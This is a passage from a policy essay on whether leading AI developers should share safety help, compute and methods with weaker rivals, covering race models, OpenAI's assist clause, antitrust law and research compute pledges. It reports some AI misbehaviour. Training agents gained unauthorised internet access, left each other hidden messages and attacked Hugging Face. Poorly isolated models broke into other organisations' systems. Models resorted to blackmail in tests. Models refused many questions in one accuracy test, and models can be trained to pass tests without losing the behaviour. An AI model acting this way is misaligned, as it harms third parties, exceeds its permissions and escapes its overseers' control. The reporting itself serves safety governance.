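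Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the risk depend only on the most advanced firm. If this is right, the strong developer in the invented example gains nothing directly from making its rival safer. The assumption is plausible for a loss of control that only the most advanced AI could cause, but much less plausible for criminals using a stolen model to attack hospitals, because that model need not be the best.

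### Taking more risk once protected

A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because something has made a given action less dangerous. It differs from moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version gives a state its best chance of winning but also carries the greatest danger of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that waits may learn more, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1 and losing the race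 lowers the loser's by e, which is less than 1, so both would rather lose than have a disaster.

In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. It also has a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly, compared with 5 percent for the strongest version. A state has a 25 percent chance of reaching the next level of knowledge in each period. Solving the model for two states that are one level short of mastery shows how a safety improvement can backfire:

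- If the strongest version has a 22 percent chance of disaster, both states can settle on the weaker one, and the race ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time.
- If safety research cuts the 22 percent to 18 percent, each state would gain by switching to the strongest version, so both do. The race then ends in disaster about 19 percent of the time.
- The research has to cut the figure to about 8 percent before the race is safer than it was at the start.

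Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work with a rival until the work greatly reduces the danger. Alternatively, researchers could make the weaker version of the technology safer, so that states have more reason to prefer it. Small safety improvements are most likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they may already be using the strongest version regardless of the risk.

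Risk jumps suddenly because states in the model can choose only between a few separate versions. A company that could adjust its plans gradually might offset only part of the improvement. In the model, risk compensation can cancel the benefit of help, but the model does not measure how often AI developers behave this way. Waiting to help can also do harm, because a developer that would not have become bolder goes unprotected in the meantime.

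Safety progress can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Both firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, the leader pauses when it gets too far above the threshold, until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Faster safety progress leads firms to hold back under a wider range of conditions because it shortens the wait during a pause. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, the safety improvement makes the most dangerous option more attractive. A donor therefore needs to know whether its method would shorten a pause or make the recipient more likely to deploy something it had been avoiding.

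### When catching up makes a rival more careful

Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests that a donor should never help a rival catch up, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the effect of help depends on enmity and the weaker state's chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state has little chance of winning, it deploys a risky version only once it has caught up, so helping it raises the risk. If enmity is high and the weaker state has a reasonable chance of winning, it gambles on a version it doesn't fully understand. Helping it catch up then lowers the risk, because it could achieve the same performance more safely.

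Outside powers could in principle make such a race safer by helping the weaker state catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally, because enmity and capability are hard to measure and a donor that misjudged them could raise the risk. Reducing enmity is a better aim because doing so never raises the risk in their model.

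Limited experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

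The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. The evidence for this is weak because the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Players also risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for both.

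A rival's behaviour was a much more reliable predictor of unsafe choices. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. If developers respond similarly, a donor that wants its recipient to be careful should be careful itself and let the recipient see that it is.

### Giving general computing power

The invented example involves testers, who can do little except make a model safer. But a developer that receives chips can use them for testing or for training a stronger model, and competition affects which it chooses.

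*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a firm would be exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win.

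With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can do both kinds of work. This somewhat supports giving compute to an existing developer in a small field, rather than using it to create another competitor. But the result assumes that every firm gets more resources, so it doesn't directly show what happens when only the weakest does.

Sharing the results of research may work differently from sharing chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three laboratories, each choosing what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the laboratories compete, it takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same share for all three, it takes 69 months and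 the chance is about 4 percent. The 75 percent comes from an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

Gan concludes that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Armstrong and colleagues' formula instead gives zero safety when two teams are level, because their teams can still win by skipping precautions, whereas in Gan's model any advance is immediately available to everyone. A single gift that narrows a lead could therefore be dangerous even if permanent, complete sharing would be safe. Gan acknowledges that complete sharing is unlikely in practice, because laboratories publish late and keep some research private. Anything they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

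### Help in exchange for slower development

Gan's results suggest that slowing down could reduce the risk much more than extra safety work. Forcing every laboratory to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent. But one laboratory slowing down by itself achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them, because the others slow down only partly. A leader might do better to offer help on condition that the recipient slows down too.

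Stafford and Trager model such an exchange between two states. Each can pay for AI research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, which greatly benefits the first state to build it and greatly harms the other. Under the proposed deal, the weaker state does no research of its own. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

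The weaker state gains knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to finish first. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader tries anything new. That reduction depends on the leader's tested discoveries also being safe for the weaker state, which they may not be if it uses them in different conditions.

Whether both sides would accept the deal depends on the gap between them. If ordinary AI discoveries bring only small benefits, a state that is far enough behind will take the deal or give up racing anyway. If those benefits are larger and the prize for transformative AI is high, *The IAEA Solution* finds that the gap must be neither too small nor too large for a deal to work. In one numerical example, a deal works only when the weaker state is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the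 leader has too little to fear from it to keep sharing.

Money can be a worse incentive than knowledge. If the leader pays the weaker state not to do research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The weaker state can foresee this and may refuse to stop. A single large payment or an outright gift of chips doesn't solve the problem, because the weaker state could take it and race anyway. The leader could instead rent out computing power and cut it off if the recipient broke its promise, but the recipient might fear losing access once the leader was far enough ahead.

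Stafford and Trager find that deals are sometimes possible even if the leader can't see whether the weaker state is doing secret research. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They also find, in *Racing to Ruin*, that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until there is a disaster. Help in exchange for restraint should therefore probably include a way to check compliance, such as outside access to records of large training runs.

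Such an exchange also leaves out most less-resourced actors. A country with no prospect of building advanced AI has no research to give up, so a leading developer thinking only of its own safety has no reason to offer it anything.

### Safety methods and the limit of prudence

Sharing methods that can't make the recipient's AI more capable avoids most of these problems. For example, a better way to protect a model from theft doesn't help a company train a stronger one, so sharing it leaves the donor's lead intact. Rivals have shared such help before. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War.

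Few AI safety methods can be cleanly separated from capability. Training with human feedback, for example, has also been a commercial success. Before sharing a method, a donor could ask whether it would help the recipient finish sooner or sell more. If so, the donor should treat it more like chips and consider asking for something in return. Even a method that does neither could lead to risk compensation, so the donor also needs to ask what the recipient would do if its current system became safer.

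A prudent strong developer would also stop helping at some point. Suppose that in the invented example each further unit of help cuts the weak developer's remaining risk by two-fifths, from 12 percent to 7.2, then 4.3, 2.6 and 1.6, while the first unit kept at home would still cut the strong developer's risk from 5 to 4 percent. The strong developer should give away five units and keep the sixth, because the sixth would reduce risk more at home. It should stop there even if the weak developer still has only a hundredth as many chips. If the weak developer later trained a more dangerous model, the strong developer would have a reason to start helping again.

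## Help between competing developers

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Lawyers call this promise the assist clause. OpenAI made it because it worried that the last stage of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

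### OpenAI's assist clause

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It left the details of any assistance to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that the clause would typically apply once a rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI didn't say who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious. Presumably it would do both itself, although rivals keep their strongest models and training plans secret. The trigger is even easier to avoid because it also depends on whether the rival is likely to build AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI gives a rival a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 65 percent, the rival has passed the typical threshold, but OpenAI can still say that it expects to get there first. Two evenly matched companies could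 both pass 50 percent without either having to stop competing.

Judging a rival's safety may be harder still. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). If he can't vouch for one of OpenAI's closest competitors, it seems unlikely that any other project would qualify for help.

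"Assisting" could mean lending chips, sending engineers, handing over model weights or paying some bills. OpenAI didn't say how much help it would give, whether it would stop selling its own products in the meantime, or when the help would end. The obvious end point is the completion of AGI, but the rival's project might stall after a year, and the Charter has no rule for when OpenAI could start competing again.

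Under the clause, help also goes to the leader, whereas under a duty of assistance it would go to whoever lacks something. A start-up with few chips would get nothing unless it overtook OpenAI, perhaps by discovering a much cheaper way to train models. The clause is meant to serve safety rather than fairness. Race models such as that of Armstrong and colleagues give this reasoning some support, since a leader with a longer lead has less to gain by skipping precautions.

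But if OpenAI gave its chips and staff to the leader, one project would control much more of the world's AI capability. In the same Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman now seems more worried about concentration than he was about the race. Euronews (2026) quotes an April 2026 blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the solution was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping any single project finish first would be a mistake, however careful the project was.

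### Whether the promise still stands

Later that month OpenAI published five new principles, which do not include the assist clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews reported the change as the end of OpenAI's promise to step aside.

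That is probably too strong, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 and the company had made commitments about it to two state governments. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise its non-profit parent, set conditions for not objecting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new for-profit company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it must also publish the Charter.

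These commitments protect the clause only weakly. OpenAI's non-profit parent must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as moving either headquarters out of the state, but rewriting the Charter isn't one of them. California and OpenAI are also the only parties to the agreement, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would probably have no way to enforce the promise.

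Not For Private Gain, a group that monitors the reorganisation, counted the clause among the commitments that survived it. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still accepted the clause, and to describe its preparations (Not For Private Gain, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. The silence is hard to defend, because Altman promised in the April principles to be transparent about when, how and why those principles change.

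OpenAI and its rivals have begun to discuss a different kind of cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman told Fortune that the industry should put egos and competition aside on safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Days later, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

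A joint slowdown is more realistic for evenly matched companies than the assist clause, because each company keeps its chips and products and none has to admit that a rival is winning. But it gives nothing directly to anyone outside the leading group.

### Safety hoarding

A developer could help weaker rivals much more cheaply by publishing its safety methods. Some AI researchers worry that leading companies instead practise safety hoarding, keeping safety research private to gain an advantage. A company might want to sell a more reliable product than its rivals, or avoid publicising faults in its own models. It might also expect regulators to require a technique that only it has. Weaker developers must then repeat the research or release their models without it.

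A company's incentive to withhold safety methods probably depends on the kind of safety. A hospital will pay more for a chatbot that recommends fewer wrong doses, so a company gains from keeping the method to itself. A lower risk of global catastrophe is much less of a selling point because it benefits everyone, including other companies' customers. Withholding for commercial reasons is therefore likely to be more common for methods that improve everyday reliability than for those that reduce catastrophic risk. Many methods do both, though. For example, a technique that stops a model from running unauthorised tasks saves the customer money and also makes a loss of control less likely.

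Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study that self-driving car companies rarely share crash data partly because they treat safety knowledge as a competitive edge. Passengers care a great deal about crashes, and regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road. AI companies face less pressure of either kind, so they may have less to gain from keeping safety knowledge to themselves.

There is evidence that AI companies withhold research, but much less evidence of why. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. This is the best evidence of a commercial motive, but the embargo covered AI research in general. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer,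 wrote a few months later that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished. Anthropic researchers, speaking anonymously, have described a policy of publishing safety work even at some commercial cost, while admitting that not everything is published.

Most unpublished work may have an innocent explanation. Turning an internal result into a paper can take weeks that the team would rather spend on its next experiment, and many results are too small to be worth the effort. Publishing some results, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards, would also help attackers. Companies do publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, and the report drew hostile news coverage. Such coverage may discourage other companies from publishing, even if they have no interest in hoarding their results.

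If a result would be dangerous in the hands of criminals, a company can still share it in confidence with other developers. Refusing to do so would suggest to outsiders that the company is protecting its lead, unless it distrusts the other developers' security.

### Sharing among the largest developers

The main channel for sharing in confidence is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members can voluntarily tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public, so outsiders can't tell how much information members exchange or whether anyone acts on it.

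An accident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how useful early warnings might be, but also that developers may fail to give them because they don't recognise the danger themselves. Not For Private Gain describes how AI agents in training at OpenAI got unauthorised access to the internet and began leaving each other messages on an improvised board. A team noticed the messages as early as May but didn't understand their significance. In July around 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, running programs on its servers and copying some of its private code. A week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

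Models from Anthropic and Meta that were accidentally left without proper isolation also got into other organisations' systems. Three of the Forum's six members have therefore had related accidents, and a prompt report from one might have helped the others. But OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to recognise the warning signs before it could share them. The victim in July was a smaller company outside the Forum, so a warning shared only among members might not have reached the organisation that most needed it.

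In a separate exercise in 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

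A company's own testers tend to look for faults they already know about, so a rival's tests can find others. However, the exercise covered only models that were already public. Testing before release would have let the companies fix the faults before customers encountered them.

No smaller developer took part. Others could read the published results, but nobody tested their models. Mutual testing works as a trade, and a developer with three safety engineers has little to offer a company with hundreds. The smaller developer may have more to gain, since nobody may have checked its models for even the obvious faults. A leading developer that wanted to reduce the total risk would sometimes have to test a weaker developer's model when the only return is that a rival becomes safer.

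The next joint project may have the same limited membership. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Public standards would give less-resourced developers free guidance on what to test. But if three of the richest developers write the standards alone, the standards may require tests that only rich developers can afford.

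### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without considering their possible benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks fear of antitrust law can prevent useful cooperation even where the companies would win in court. He suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models. A joint pause in development carries greater legal risk because it could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead returned to this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause.

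OpenAI's assist clause could run into the same difficulty. A company may decide by itself to stop competing, because the ban applies to agreements. But a rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and the two would then have an agreement that one of them would stop making a competing product. Two companies would run the same risk if they tried the exchange that Stafford and Trager model, in which the weaker side gives up its own research in return for the leader's older discoveries.

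Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. The statute excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. Alternatively, Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats.

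Two other remedies don't need Congress. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Companies could also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. Both would be quicker than legislation, but neither would stop private parties from suing.

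In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public calls to slow down don't prove a secret agreement, but the case shows that even talking about cooperation can lead to legal costs.

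An exemption could let companies use talks about safety to limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Amodei has asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation, and having a government official attend the talks would answer part of this objection. A US waiver would not exempt the companies from European law, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that they have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

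The antitrust problem is much smaller when a leader helps a weak developer without asking for anything in return. Publishing a method requires no agreement with a competitor, and free testing for a small company would usually make the market more competitive. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for not sharing with small developers, unless the help comes with a promise to slow down or stay out of a market.

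Pooling compute is more complicated because its effect depends on who can use the pool. Felstead lists sharing computing power for safety work as one way companies could collaborate, and says it would support smaller laboratories. Suppose three leading developers pool chips for safety tests. If small developers can use the pool too, it lowers their costs and is easier to defend under the rule of reason. If only the three leaders can use it, it saves them money and leaves everyone else further behind. The leaders have little commercial reason to open the pool, but a regulator could give them one by making access for smaller developers a condition of approval.

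### Publishing safety methods but not capabilities

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its AI research, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Under a similar proposal for states, they would publish alignment methods, which are ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, but keep secret the research that makes models more capable. Weaker states could then build safer systems without reducing the leading states' advantage.

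The objection is that safety research and capabilities research overlap, as they did in training with human feedback. Another example is scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise an AI system on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided, perhaps by having a second system look for mistakes in the first one's work. Developers need this to find out whether a very capable model is deceiving them, but if they can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, they can also train the model to give better answers. A state that published its best oversight methods might therefore help a rival build a stronger model as well as a safer one.

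This is a serious objection to publishing everything labelled alignment, but it applies much less to some safety work. A report on how agents escaped from a test environment helps other developers fix similar weaknesses and adds little to what their models can do. The same is true of methods for protecting model weights from theft. Tests for dangerous behaviour fall in between, because a developer can train its model to pass the test without removing the behaviour. States could readily publish escape reports and security methods once any flaws they reveal have been fixed, and decide case by case about training methods.

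Someone would have to decide which safety methods to share, and a state that wants to keep its lead will be tempted to classify useful ones as capabilities research. A trusted intermediary could review doubtful cases and could pass a method to a limited group of developers instead of publishing it. However, rival states might struggle to agree on an intermediary they all trust.

Leading companies release some safety tools for anyone to use. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safe practices by developers everywhere among the company's aims. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another and a third scores the results. The same month OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a safety policy the developer writes. The smaller model can run on a single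 good consumer graphics card.

A weaker developer, such as a start-up, could use gpt-oss-safeguard to screen its chatbot's answers with almost no new equipment, though someone would have to write a sensible policy and check the tool's mistakes. Petri needs more skilled work, because a person has to decide which behaviours to look for and whether a worrying conversation reveals a real fault. It also uses computing power for three models at once.

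Download counts would be poor evidence that such tools help weaker developers, since most copies may go to students, or to large companies that already have good tests. A small developer's report that it used a tool to find a fault and fixed it before release would be better evidence. A leading company could encourage such reports by lending an engineer for a few weeks to the first developers that try its tool.

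## Compute and model access for outside researchers and defenders

A small laboratory can download Petri for free, but it needs chips to run it and can't test a model that another company keeps private. Chip time and access to unreleased models are scarcer than software, so their owners have to choose who gets them. In 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, promised computing power to safety researchers in Britain, and Anthropic let selected organisations use an unreleased model to find security flaws in software.

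### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power over five years to researchers in Britain who study the safety and security of AI agents. The researchers will receive access to chips rather than cash. The chips will be in British data centres belonging to cloud companies in Nvidia's partner network. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet chosen the cloud providers or agreed terms with them when it made the announcement.

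Most of the computing power is for Britain's wider community of AI safety researchers. The rest is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories: BOLD, which the University of Oxford leads, and SOFAIR, which University College London leads. Nvidia did not disclose how much each recipient would get, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) reported that a week later Imperial had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

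Press accounts of the pledge also give no rules on who else may apply or who would choose between applicants. This matters most to researchers outside the three named institutions, who may not have a colleague to ask about getting chip time and so need a published application form and deadline.

The recipients must use the computing power for research that makes agents safer and more secure, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). But neither BOLD nor SOFAIR appears to be mainly a safety laboratory. BOLD is developing AI systems that learn and adapt, and the University of Oxford describes it as a programme to transform how people develop AI. SOFAIR works on new open-source designs for AI models. Both may do valuable safety research, but they could use the same chips to train a more capable agent, so someone needs to check how the recipients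 use them. Nvidia could, for example, require a short public description of every project.

At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would buy 16.7 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,900 chips continuously. That is a lot for university groups, but only about 1/13,400 of what the biggest US technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 percent a year, and rental prices fall to match, the pledge's last $50 million will buy nearly five times as much computation as its first.

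The gift probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million. Dina points out that this figure is Nvidia's valuation of the computing power, not an agreed price. Cloud companies normally charge more than their costs, so if supplying the chips cost 60 percent of the usual price, the gift would cost $150 million. Nvidia also benefits because its partners run its chips and the researchers will work with Nvidia's security software for agents.

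The chips are still just as useful to the researchers, but Nvidia's pledge fits the modest principle of beneficence, under which people should provide large benefits to others when they can do so while giving up little, better than any principle that requires a real sacrifice. Nvidia also seems to have chosen the size of the gift without estimating what British researchers need. Five days earlier it had promised four times as much, $1 billion over five years, to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers.

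EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the pledge as computing capacity rather than grant payments, so recipients can't use it to pay salaries. This is a smaller problem for BOLD and SOFAIR, because the British government has promised the two laboratories up to £60 million over six years. A safety group without such funding may have nobody to design the experiments. A charity or public funder could solve this by paying for one researcher in each small group that wins computing time.

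Nvidia has pledged support for five years, whether or not researchers still need it afterwards, and the announcement as reported includes no plan for the sixth year. A fixed term lets people plan, but a three-year doctoral project that began in the fourth year would outlast the support. Nvidia could reduce the problem by deciding on renewal a year or two before the end, or by promising to support any project it had already accepted until it is finished.

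### Grants and shared machines

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, offers researchers computing power and grants of up to £1 million each. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. The project began with £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic. After OpenAI and others joined, the total reached £27 million in February 2026. That month, the institute announced that the first round would support 60 projects in eight countries.

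The whole fund, about $36 million, is smaller than one year of Nvidia's pledge. But a grant can pay for people, and the institute accepts applicants from abroad. It also publishes a research agenda, so applicants know which problems it wants to solve.

The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource serves a much wider group. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, started the pilot in January 2024 with computing time from other federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a proposal, and several hundred teams have received support. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its first priorities, but the pilot also supports work in fields such as medicine and climate science.

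In 2023 the federal task force that designed the resource estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, almost nine times Nvidia's annual pledge, though only part of the federal money would go to safety research. Even if the House committee's bill becomes law, Congress will still have to approve the funding, as it does for other research programmes.

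| | Nvidia's pledge | Alignment Project | US research resource (pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | Nvidia, through cloud companies | Public bodies, charities and companies | Federal agencies and companies |
| What they give | Computing power worth $50 million a year | Grants of up to £1 million, and cloud credits | Computing time, data, models and tools |
| To whom | Researchers in Britain, including three named institutions | Researchers in Britain and abroad | Researchers and teachers at American institutions |
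| On what condition | Research on the safety and security of agents | A successful proposal on alignment | A successful proposal in any of many fields |
| Until when | Five years | The end of each grant | The end of each award, with the programme's future up to Congress |

It is too early to say how much any of these schemes has improved safety. The Alignment Project has funded sixty projects on a range of ideas, but that count doesn't measure their effect on safety, and some of them will fail. Better evidence would be a developer changing a model or abandoning a method because of a funded researcher's findings. Funders could ask researchers to describe such cases in their final reports, as well as cases where they warned a developer and the developer did nothing.

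None of the three schemes defines how much computing power would be enough for safety researchers. One possible threshold is the point at which good proposals no longer fail for lack of chips. Suppose reviewers judge 100 proposals worth supporting and the programme has computing power for 40. The shortfall is the computing power the other 60 need. If the programme can support nearly all the proposals reviewers approve two years later, donors would do better to spend the next dollar on salaries. This target depends on what researchers want to study, so it would rise as models became larger, but it would not require universities to have as much computing power as OpenAI.

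### Where more safety compute could come from

An AI developer that wanted more compute for safety could take it from serving customers or from building more capable models. Gan compared these two sources in November 2026, using a model of competing laboratories. In the model's baseline case, more safety compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

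The two results describe almost the same improvement, although the first looks more than twice as good. If danger builds up over time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe can be written as e^(−H), where H is the total hazard. In the first case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, so H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. In the second, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The extra compute removes nearly half of the hazard in both cases, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more percentage points in the first only because there was more hazard to remove.

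The numbers in Gan's model, including the starting chance of catastrophe, come partly from outside estimates chosen to make it resemble the real world. The effect of safety compute is also very uncertain, because nobody has been able to compare disaster rates in AI industries with and without extra safety compute. If laboratories are short of good ideas or of people to interpret experiments, five times as many chips might help much less than the model suggests. Such a model is more useful for seeing how different policies work than for predicting the chance of disaster.

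The effect of giving more compute to safety work depends on where a laboratory takes it from. Consider a hypothetical laboratory that uses 50 units of compute for customers, 45 for capability research and 5 for safety. If it moves 20 units from customers to safety, it loses two-fifths of the compute that earns its revenue, but its capability research continues at full speed. If it takes the 20 units from capability research, it keeps its customers but has 44 percent less compute for building stronger models. The second choice slows development as well as providing compute for safety work, and Gan's earlier results suggest that slowing down can reduce the risk much more than safety work does.

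The laboratory might still prefer to take the compute from customers, because it would lose revenue but avoid a delay in research that could let rivals overtake it. That risk depends on what its rivals do. If every laboratory takes 20 units from capability research, none falls behind, but a laboratory that does so alone loses its position. Taking compute from customers also slows research later, because revenue from customers pays for the next generation of chips.

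Some customers would lose more than others. A company with too few chips would probably limit its free service before it turned away a paying customer such as a bank. Many of the people with the strongest claim to benefit from AI would then lose access, such as a nurse in a rural clinic who can't pay for a subscription. A developer could avoid this by raising prices for its heaviest users instead.

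Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 moving compute out of capability research. If slowing capability research matters as much as Gan's results imply, this would be better for safety than taking compute from customers. But outsiders would not necessarily get any of it, because the developer could give it all to its own safety team or use it to answer more customer questions.

A rule meant to help outsiders would have to reserve a share for them. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and moves a tenth of it out of capability research. Reserving 5 percent of that $1 billion for outside researchers would give them $50 million a year, which is as much as Nvidia's pledge but only 0.5 percent of the developer's total compute budget.

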